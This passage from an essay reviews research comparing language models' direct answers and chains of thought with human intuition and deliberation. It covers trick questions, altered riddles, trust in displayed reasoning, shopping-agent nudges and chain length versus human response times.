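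As a claim about ability, this is no longer true of the best models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 questions about everyday causes and effects for *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. They counted "colder" as correct because the soup is not on the stove.

The 142 people tested got 71% right on average. Google's Gemma 4 31B did about as well when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek R1 got 90%, though R1 is a reasoning model, so a chain of thought may have helped it.

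It is less clear whether models do this with anything like a model of the world. There is at least a resemblance to Kahneman's account of surprise, since a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers measure how surprising a token is with a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Studdiford and Lupyan note that surprisal is a good proxy for how long people take to read a text, even when it is calculated with GPT-2, a small, old model. This suggests that the continuations a model rates as probable are similar to those people expect. But a model could learn which words usually follow others without representing the events the words describe, so surprisal can't show whether it represents those events.

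Kahneman's caveat still applies to other parts of System 1. He said that emotions come to people in the same way as words and ideas, and a language model's direct answer has no obvious equivalent of emotions.

### The same operation for every token

A language model produces every token in the same way, whether the token is part of a direct answer or a long argument. Sceptics conclude that the model has no separate system for slow thinking.

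Kambhampati and colleagues illustrate this with what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", when one of its models wrote "aha" while working on a problem, as though it had suddenly realised something. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind, but the researchers argue that the model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only because the text now contains one more token.

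They are right that the word is not evidence of a sudden insight, but it could still affect what the model writes next. The next pass has access to all the text so far, including any failed attempt, and after a word like "aha" or "wait", a correction may be more likely to follow than another line of the same argument.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest describing a chain of thought more neutrally, as text that the model adds to its own prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful when:

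P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone)

Under this formula, A doesn't have to make sense to a human reader, but it could still be reasoning. Someone who writes down 340 and 68 while multiplying 17 by 24 also becomes more likely to get the right answer, because those numbers are the partial products. To find out whether a model's added text helps for the same kind of reason, researchers have to experiment on the text.

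The best reply to the argument from a single operation is that the human brain may work in the same way. The same kinds of brain cells are active when a person recognises a face and when they do long division, yet nobody concludes that long division isn't deliberate. Frankish's theory already allows for this, and some psychologists deny that people have two systems at all. The argument therefore refutes the claim that a language model contains a separate reasoning system, but it doesn't distinguish models from people.

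### Similar answers from different processes

A person and a model can give the same answers for different reasons. The neuroscientist David Marr, known for his work on vision, provided a standard way to describe this by distinguishing three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- The computational theory is about what goal the system has and why, as VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021* explains.
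- The level of representation and algorithm is about the form in which the system stores information and the steps it carries out.
- The level of implementation is about the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as brain cells or computer chips.

Suppose three people multiply 17 by 24. One splits the problem into 340 + 68, another adds up 24 seventeens, and the third remembers the answer from a table. All three get 408. They have the same goal and the same kind of brain, but they use different algorithms. The claim that a model deliberates is mostly about its algorithm, so correct answers are weak evidence that the model deliberates.

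Mistakes are often more informative than correct answers. If the first person forgets to carry the 1 when adding 340 and 68, they get 308. If the second person loses count and adds 17 one time too many, they get 425. Two systems that regularly make the same unusual mistakes are more likely to work in a similar way than two that both give correct answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan compared people's mistakes with those of 46 language models. Across 22 types of question, people and a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters had trouble with the same types (a correlation of 0.89). Within a type, the agreement across individual questions was only moderate.

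Irrelevant details affected both people and models. When the question was about coffee on a table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when the question was about stew. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and even gave reasons for them, so people were not just guessing or distracted.

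Some of these mistakes may be less foolish than they look. In ordinary conversation, people mention a stove for a reason, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. Still, this assumption comes from knowing what people do with stew, which fits the researchers' view that people answer by matching the whole situation to familiar patterns.

Since similar behaviour can't prove that the process is similar, Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models. They studied attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, in three steps:

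1. They made small changes to each question. In a question about a painting north of Ali, for example, changing "painting" to "mountain" leaves the correct answer the same, while changing "north" to "south" reverses it.
2. They ran the model on the original question but replaced the activity of one head with its activity on the changed question. If the model's answer shifted more when the change was to an irrelevant detail, they classed the head as sensitive to content. If it shifted more when the change was to the relation that mattered, they classed the head as sensitive to abstract structure.
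3. They switched off increasing numbers of each kind of head and measured how closely the model's answers still matched people's.

Switching off the content-sensitive attention heads quickly made the smaller Gemma model less like people. Switching off the heads sensitive to abstract structure had less effect than switching off heads at random. Across 15 models, the content heads again mattered most.

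Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. If so, calling a model a mere pattern matcher doesn't distinguish it from a person. The result also supports the view that a single process accounts for most reasoning in both.

However, the evidence about people is indirect. The researchers could switch off parts of a model but not parts of a person, so they had to infer the human process from behaviour. Marr's levels are a reason to be wary of that kind of inference. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human habits without sharing the process behind them. The two models that beat people, GPT-5.2 and R1, made mistakes that were less like people's.

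Studdiford and Lupyan don't rule out that people and language models have internal models of the world. They found attention heads that respond to abstract structure, and they point out that a person who makes one of these mistakes can reconsider and recognise it. Their experiment tested ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so it doesn't show what happens when people or models work through a problem slowly.

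### Whether "thinking" makes people too trusting

Another objection, from Kambhampati and colleagues, is that calling a model's intermediate tokens "thinking" gives users unwarranted confidence in them. Training typically rewards only the final answer, so the steps before it need not be valid. Yet they often read like a person's rough notes, with "hmm" and "wait a minute", and this familiar style may lead users to assume that the reasoning is sound.

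Kambhampati and colleagues give the development of DeepSeek R1 as an example of the priorities this encourages. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek trained the released version further to make the chains readable. Kambhampati's group says this made the answers less accurate without any measured improvement in the validity of the steps. The group would rather let models write whatever helps them, even if no one can read it, and have people or programs check the solutions.

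Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), from the same research group, tested the effect on trust in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed secondary-school graduates R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25 and varied what each group saw alongside the answer.

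| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In this experiment, people who saw the chain of thought accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw nothing, and they accepted more of the right ones, so their judgement improved overall. People accepted wrong answers more often only when they saw the one-sided argument, and even that difference of four percentage points could be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The figures therefore don't support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the experiment as showing that chains of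 thought and their summaries make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Another result fits the worry better. When people said a chain had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong. But they may have found the chain helpful because they already believed the answer. Similarly, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning contained errors.

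People seem to admire deliberation for its own sake. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies, 11 with human participants and two with ChatGPT. Participants read short descriptions of people who solved problems either by following their intuition or by reflecting for a long time. Some descriptions also said whether the person's answers were usually right or wrong. Participants rated how well the person reasoned from 0 to 10, and in most studies also rated how smart the person was and whether they would follow the person's advice.

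Participants rated deliberate reasoners higher than intuitive ones throughout. The difference was largest when the description didn't mention accuracy, but it remained when both reasoners were right 95% of the time and when both were right only 5% of the time. The researchers found the same preference in France and India. In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on someone to solve a problem correctly. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberate reasoner and 22% on the equally accurate intuitive one.

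The preference seems largely intuitive. It persisted when participants had about six seconds to read and rate a description while remembering a pattern of crosses. In the most demanding version, the gap for descriptions that didn't mention accuracy was 1.9 points under these restrictions and 2.8 points without them.

ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 gave ratings very similar to people's, differing by an average of 0.62 and 0.44 points respectively. The models probably learned this preference from human writing. Their ratings are evidence of what people commonly say about good thinking, but they don't show how the models reason.

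The 13 studies described only people, so none tested trust in machines. De Neys and Raoelison suggest that people might also trust an AI system more if it appears to deliberate. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that researchers still need to study how the presentation of a model's reasoning affects public trust.

The objection to the word "thinking" itself is plausible but has little direct support. Palod and colleagues varied the text people saw but not its label. A better test would show everyone the same text, label it "thinking" for some and "intermediate text" for others, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts.

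### Shorthand for two ways of running a model

A more modest defence of the comparison survives most of these objections. Roitman uses the terms as a "conceptual analogy" for how much computation a system does and in what order, and explicitly doesn't claim that neural networks think the way people do. Similarly, "fast" can mean running a language model without a chain of thought, and "slow" can mean running it with one.

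The distinction is useful in practice. A company that sorts thousands of emails a minute may care more about delay and cost than about the occasional mistake, and a direct answer is usually enough. A mathematician who wants a proof can wait for several thousand tokens of reasoning. Neither needs to know whether the model is conscious or has a second system.

Even as shorthand, "System 1" and "System 2" can confuse people, because Kambhampati and colleagues give models one label and Roitman gives the same models the other. The terms "direct answer" and "chain of thought" avoid this problem because they describe only what the model writes.

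## Whether language models make intuitive errors that reasoning corrects

If a direct answer is like intuition and a chain of thought is like deliberation, models should often give the intuitive but wrong answer when they respond directly, and should do better when they write out steps first. One generation of models behaved roughly like this. Later models mostly avoid these errors with or without writing out steps, and on some tasks a chain of thought makes their answers worse.

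### How the lures appeared and disappeared

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They used 150 new problems modelled on the CRT, 50 for each of Frederick's three originals, because earlier studies had copied the originals word for word and models had probably seen those in training. In one problem, a growing colony of bats fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to work out when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, and the lure is 30.

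| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models rarely gave the lure because they hardly understood the questions. GPT-1 answered the one about the bats with "a lot". To give the lure of 30 days, a model has to recognise that the question is about half of something that takes 60 days. Larger models therefore gave fewer nonsensical answers and more lures, and GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the lure much more often than people did. The ChatGPT models then largely stopped giving it.

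The researchers found the same pattern with 50 questions that require knowledge instead of arithmetic, like the one about Moses and the Ark. One asked for the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers asked it in a new session where the church is. They counted the first answer as a lure only if the model then named the right city. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the lure 72% of the time and people 64%, while ChatGPT-4 spotted the false assumption in 88% of the questions.

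Written steps seemed a likely reason for the improvement, since almost all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the CRT problems included them and none of GPT-3-davinci-003's did. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive wrong answers fell from 80% to 29% of all answers. But its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because its algebra was often wrong, and other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%.

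### Right answers without written steps

Hagendorff and colleagues then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, while ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%. Intuitive but wrong answers rose from zero to 10% of ChatGPT-4's responses, so the written steps had prevented some intuitive errors, but it still solved most problems without them.

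This counts against the expectation that direct answers will be wrong and chains of thought will correct them. It resembles what Bago and De Neys found in people, who often gave the right answer to a trick problem within three seconds. If it is false that people can reach the right answer only by deliberating, there is no reason to assume it is true of models.

Hagendorff and colleagues compared the accurate direct answers to a well-developed intuition, and showed how a model could acquire one. They gave GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples before each problem, without asking it to write any steps. Each type of problem has a shortcut that always works:

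- For problems like the bat and ball, subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result. Accuracy rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples.
- For problems like the widgets, repeat the time in the question. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples.
- For problems like the lily pads, subtract one from the total time. Accuracy rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples.

A model that has learned these shortcuts will do well on the CRT without having to resist an intuitive wrong answer. The researchers acknowledged that the ChatGPT models might have seen enough similar problems in training to do this. They thought this less likely for questions like the one about Moses, which vary much more.

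The models may also do a short calculation internally. The bat-and-ball problem takes one subtraction and one division, which a network with dozens of layers may be able to do in a single forward pass. A correct direct answer doesn't show whether the model calculated it, used a shortcut or had memorized it.

### Changing the problems

Researchers can test for shortcuts by changing a problem so that the shortcut no longer works. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with 50 of Hagendorff's problems about exponential growth. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and told them to think step by step.

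| Version | Example | Answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Infections double daily and reach the whole city on day 6. When was half the city infected? | Day 5 | 86.8% |
| Two numbers changed | They triple daily and reach everyone on day 6. When was 1/27 infected? | Day 3 | 68.5% |
| Three numbers changed | They triple every three days and reach everyone on day 36. When was 1/27 infected? | Day 27 | 53.1% |
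| Letters added | They triple every 3X days and reach everyone on day 6Y. When was 1/27 infected? | Day 6Y − 9X | 20.9% |

Subtracting one from the total works only for the original problem. The models' accuracy fell on the altered problems, as one would expect if they rely on this shortcut, but those problems are also harder. A person has to notice that 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, then count back three triplings by multiplying three by the length of each. Human accuracy did not fall significantly, but the human sample was five researchers from the same laboratory, each of whom answered a fifth of the problems, so the comparison doesn't establish how much harder the altered problems are.

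Ma and colleagues also kept the wording similar but changed the principle. In one set, infections grew by a constant amount each day instead of doubling. This made the problem easier. Something that grows steadily from zero reaches half its final size in half the time, so the answer that was a lure in the original was correct here. The models' average accuracy nevertheless fell from 86.8% to 12.5%, and they usually treated the growth as exponential.

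OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was not significantly less accurate when the numbers were changed, so it had probably learned more than a shortcut for the original numbers. But it solved only 10% of the problems in which the principle was changed. Most of its wrong answers would have been correct for the original problems.

On CRT problems, people are tempted by the answer that simple, careless arithmetic gives, whereas these models were drawn to the well-known correct solution to the original problem, even though the altered problem no longer called for it. A long chain of thought doesn't help if the model starts by misidentifying the problem.

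### Riddles without the trick

Newer models make the same kind of mistake on famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that when researchers changed well-known riddles and logic puzzles to make them trivial, models kept the old reasoning more often than not. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes similar changes to puzzles about lockers and counterfeit coins. However, these puzzles' creators were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution and to try another change if the models didn't, so the failure rate can't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

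*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) included human participants and newer models. The researchers collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday.

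The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| Who answered | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether the models had memorised the original riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could reproduce, but less likely to answer the altered versions of those riddles correctly.

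People usually took the question "How is this possible?" literally, although a listener might reasonably expect a trick, so its wording is a weak defence of the models' errors. A better defence is that none of the models used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation. The experiment shows that current models' direct answers can depend heavily on familiar wording, but not whether a long chain of thought would correct them. The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right across both versions and usually identified when there was no trick.

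Being shaped by training doesn't by itself make these answers less like intuition, since people's intuitions often come from practice too. The relevant test is whether the learned response still works when the situation changes, and on these puzzles people adapted better than most of the models.

### Mistakes that people don't make

The CRT makes models look more human than they are, because each problem has one obvious wrong answer. Other tasks allow more kinds of error. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 tasks from the psychology of reasoning, including Wason's card puzzle, and repeated each task ten times. They recorded whether each wrong answer matched the bias psychologists had found in people.

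Across the seven models, only about 19% of the wrong answers showed the human bias. The rest contained illogical arguments, faulty calculations, or a final answer that contradicted the model's own correct reasoning. The models also gave different answers when the researchers repeated the same question.

Changes that make a task easier for people did not always help the models. GPT-4 solved the standard card puzzle in nine of ten attempts but a simplified version in only six. Claude 2 improved from three correct answers to ten when a problem about interpreting an AIDS test was simplified. Ten attempts are too few to interpret small differences, but they show that the models did not consistently benefit from simpler wording.

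These models date from 2023, and most are much weaker than current ones, so some of the errors may reflect a lack of skill. But better models do not become more like people in every respect. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models showed signs of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. On the card puzzle, they did significantly better than people in every condition except ChatGPT answering in Russian.

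Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models had trouble with the same types of everyday question. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested both on a new kind of word analogy and found that misleading similarities in meaning hurt the performance of both. How similar the errors look depends a good deal on the task, so we can't generalize from a CRT result to reasoning as a whole.

### When a chain of thought makes answers worse

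Psychologists know of tasks that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of them for models and compared direct answers with chains of thought. In three of the tasks, a chain of thought did substantial harm:

- **Hidden patterns.** A model saw 15 strings of letters that followed an unstated set of rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with a chain of thought, when guessing would give 50%.
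- **Faces.** A model looked at a face and picked the same person from five pictures that all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, though for one of them the difference could be due to chance.
- **Rules with exceptions.** A model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups and found out after each guess whether it was right. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought.

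The vehicle task shows how reasoning can cause the problem. One feature, such as colour, predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified every vehicle individually. When GPT-4o answered directly, it used the earlier feedback and soon got all ten right. With a chain of thought, it still got only eight right after 15 rounds, apparently because it kept applying the general rule. People who try to explain such groupings also look for a broad rule and learn more slowly. The disadvantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates, so the models could solve the task with a chain of thought but did not do so by default.

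Chain of thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks. In one, people choose worse apartments after deliberating because they have to remember 48 statements, each seen for four seconds. A model has all the statements in its prompt, and chain of thought mostly helped. In the second task, recognising contradictory statements, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 53% to 94% on one set, although Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse. It made no significant difference in the third, which involved imagining how far a glass of water can tilt. People may solve this by simulating the movement, and the models had no experience of moving things.

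Liu and colleagues also tested whether human psychology predicted these failures better than picking tasks at random. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought. No sample showed as large an average loss from chains of thought as their six tasks did. The researchers concluded that some tasks are hard for both people and models to do in words, but not that the two think alike.

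More recent work also finds that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that limiting the reasoning's length helped.

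Reasoning may also fail to protect a model from distraction. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to problems from a graduate economics exam. Across 38 models, the chance of a correct answer fell by 12.3 percentage points, and the drop did not differ detectably between models with and without reasoning. Models without reasoning tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models changed theirs from one attempt to the next.

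### Training a model towards either style

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to create an intuitive and a deliberate version of the same model. They used GPT-4o to help write 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer was that it obviously does because successful celebrities follow it, while the deliberate answer was based on the scientific evidence and the person's health.

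Researchers trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer one kind of answer, then tested them on other tasks. The table shows Llama's accuracy with one of the two training methods.

| Test | Original model | Intuitive version | Deliberate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SingleEq) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| Arithmetic (AddSub) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 71.4% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
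| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

The researchers concluded that deliberation suits arithmetic and intuition suits common sense. The evidence for arithmetic is fairly good, since the deliberate versions of both models improved on all six arithmetic tests. The evidence for common sense is much weaker. The intuitive versions gained less than 1.5 points on either test, and the large gap between the intuitive and deliberate versions on StrategyQA comes almost entirely from the deliberate version getting worse. With the other training method, Llama's deliberate version lost only 0.2 points on that test.

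It is also unclear whether this training changed how the models think or mainly how they write. The researchers made the two kinds of example answer almost equally long, at about 82 and 84 tokens, so that length would not explain the results. The "intuitive" examples therefore took about as many forward passes as the deliberate ones. The two kinds differed in content and tone, and training on them made one version of the model more definite and the other more hesitant. This is a difference in style of argument, not the difference between a direct answer and a chain of thought.

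### Shopping agents and nudges

Language models can also operate a web browser and buy things for a user, which exposes them to designs meant to influence human shoppers. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested two such designs, called nudges, in a simulated online grocery store. One was a preselected product, which is supposed to work automatically because keeping it takes no effort. The other was a label saying a product had the highest customer satisfaction, which works only if the shopper considers it.

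The researchers ran 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in six categories, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. The researchers alternated which product was the target, so without a nudge, agents would choose the target half the time.

| Nudge | Chose the target, reasoning off | Chose the target, high reasoning |
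|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made agents less likely to keep the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, as the researchers had predicted from dual-process theory. But the effects differed greatly between models. The reduction in keeping the preselected product came mostly from larger models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, where high reasoning lowered the share of agents that kept it from 84% to 48%. The label's effect grew mostly in smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where it rose from 91% to 99%. Some of the larger models already followed the label almost every time, so reasoning could hardly increase its effect.

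Halimeh and colleagues describe both effects as susceptibility to influence, but following the label is not clearly a mistake. An agent that knows nothing about the user's tastes has little else to go on, and customer satisfaction is relevant to which product is better. Keeping a preselected product for no reason is more clearly an error. The experiment shows that reasoning can change what influences an agent's choice, although the website's design still affects it. Because following the label may be reasonable, the results don't establish that reasoning made the agents more biased overall. The researchers limit their comparison with human thinking to behaviour and make no claim about the agents' internal processes.

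### The same error rate from a different process

Models can make human-like mistakes for reasons other than a failure to deliberate. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) studies models that answer as simulated people with different profiles. On one variant of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the intuitive wrong answer 33.3% of the time, the same rate as people after an adjustment for familiarity with the test. It also gave such answers most and least often on the same problems as people did.

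However, half of its simulated people got every problem right, so the other half must have given the lure about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers turned thinking off and used the same profiles, most of the lure answers disappeared. If a lack of deliberation caused these answers, turning thinking off should have produced more of them. The model probably used its chain of thought to work out how the person in the profile would answer, and then gave the wrong answer to match.

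Other models behaved differently in the same role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the lure, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 answers. How often a model gives the lure can therefore depend on which model it is and whether it is imitating someone. Even a perfect match with the human rate is not evidence that the model arrived at its mistakes as people do.

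## Whether written reasoning works like human deliberation

A model can make the same mistakes as people without sharing the process behind them, so researchers have also studied the steps that models write. If a chain of thought works like deliberation, models should write more on problems that take people longer, and the steps should help produce the answer. Models do write more on many such problems, but the steps help produce the answer only on some problems. People's accounts of their own thinking are not very reliable either.

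### Chain length and human response time

For *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because the time a model takes depends mostly on its hardware. Their main model was DeepSeek R1, and they repeated the comparison with five others.

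Two of the seven tasks were arithmetic, written in numerals or in words. Three involved logic: syllogisms, judging whether statements were consistent, and working out an order from comparisons between pairs. The other two were judgements about everyday causes and a set of visual puzzles called ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

Problems that took people longer also tended to get longer chains of thought from language models. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) gives within-task correlations ranging from 0.34 to 0.89, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives an average of 0.57. At a correlation of 0.57, one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

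The researchers also averaged the results for each task and found a correlation of 0.97 across tasks, but this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only seven tasks. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models and ARC took the most. An ARC puzzle requires a whole grid as its answer rather than a single number, so almost any step-by-step method would take longer on ARC than on arithmetic. The correlations within tasks are more informative because they compare problems of the same kind.

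### Three objections and the replies

In 2026 the journal that had published the paper ran three letters criticising its conclusions. Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike. In Dujmović's example, a bird and a car both take longer to travel further, but this doesn't show that the car has wings.

De Varda and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people and models both put more effort into problems that demand more, not that the two use the same steps. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the finding less relevant to whether models deliberate. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) adds that psychologists have the same problem with response times, since a longer time doesn't show which mental process caused the delay.

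Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that nobody had shown the extra tokens were useful. When they changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues suspected that it had learned how long its answers to each kind of problem should be, and was not adjusting its effort to the individual problem.

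De Varda and colleagues answered that trivial sums are a poor test, because reasoning chains still get longer as the arithmetic gets harder. Hu and Wang later checked this in two sizes of GPT-OSS by comparing addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were written in numerals but not in words, and the larger model's chains followed the same pattern.

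A general habit of writing too much would not produce such a detailed match. But the match doesn't require the model to have any sense of difficulty, because a model that writes out every step will write more when there are more steps.

In the remaining letter, Yueqing Hu argued that the written steps may only help the model generate the next tokens, without reflecting its internal computation. De Varda and colleagues agreed that a chain of thought need not be an accurate record, and said the same of people's reports of their own thinking. The length of a chain can match human response times even if its content is misleading.

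### Changing the effort setting

If the match depended on a model's effort, it should change with the effort setting. Hu, who had written one of the letters, and Wang compared low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within tasks hardly changed.

They concluded that training determines how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the effort setting only limits how much it can write. But the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the reasoning chains were about equally long at low and high effort, so the experiment can't show much about whether changing the chains would affect the match. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect as if it had one.

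Some separate evidence suggests that training matters. Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, which means training them to imitate the chains of a larger model. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports an average correlation with human response times of 0.64 for DeepSeek R1 but only 0.34 for models distilled from it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. R1 had learned through reinforcement learning which chains led to right answers, while the distilled models had only learned to imitate the resulting chains. This counts somewhat against Vankov's suspicion, because if the match came from imitating long answers to hard problems, the distilled models should have kept it.

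### Where the match holds and where it fails

All of the original tasks had correct answers. Davidson tested a task that had none, asking 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy, over a series of pairs. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The choice should be easy when only one post contains a serious slur and harder when both contain the same slur, because the reader then has to consider the topic, the replies and other details.

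People took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur. The models' reasoning chains were also longer, by 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the low end and 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B at the high end. Davidson had decided in advance what would make a choice difficult, so these results are better evidence than a correlation alone that the same feature of a problem affects both people and models.

For individual decisions, the correlation between human time and chain length was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of offensive language, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging can raise the correlation by reducing noise in individual response times, such as slow reading or a moment's distraction. If only 4% of the variation in individual times came from the posts themselves, even a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.9 × √0.04 = 0.18. The high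 figures therefore describe the average person, and chain length is a poor guide to how long any particular person will take.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, studied how humans and reasoning models choose the best explanation for something. In one of the 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader chooses whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone explains the ending better, but logic alone doesn't rule out the other answer.

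Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of problem length before comparing the response times of 120 people with the lengths of seven reasoning models' chains of thought. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. R1's was 0.33, but the difference from V3 could be due to chance, so the match may not be specific to reasoning models. People and models also struggled with the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on those it missed.

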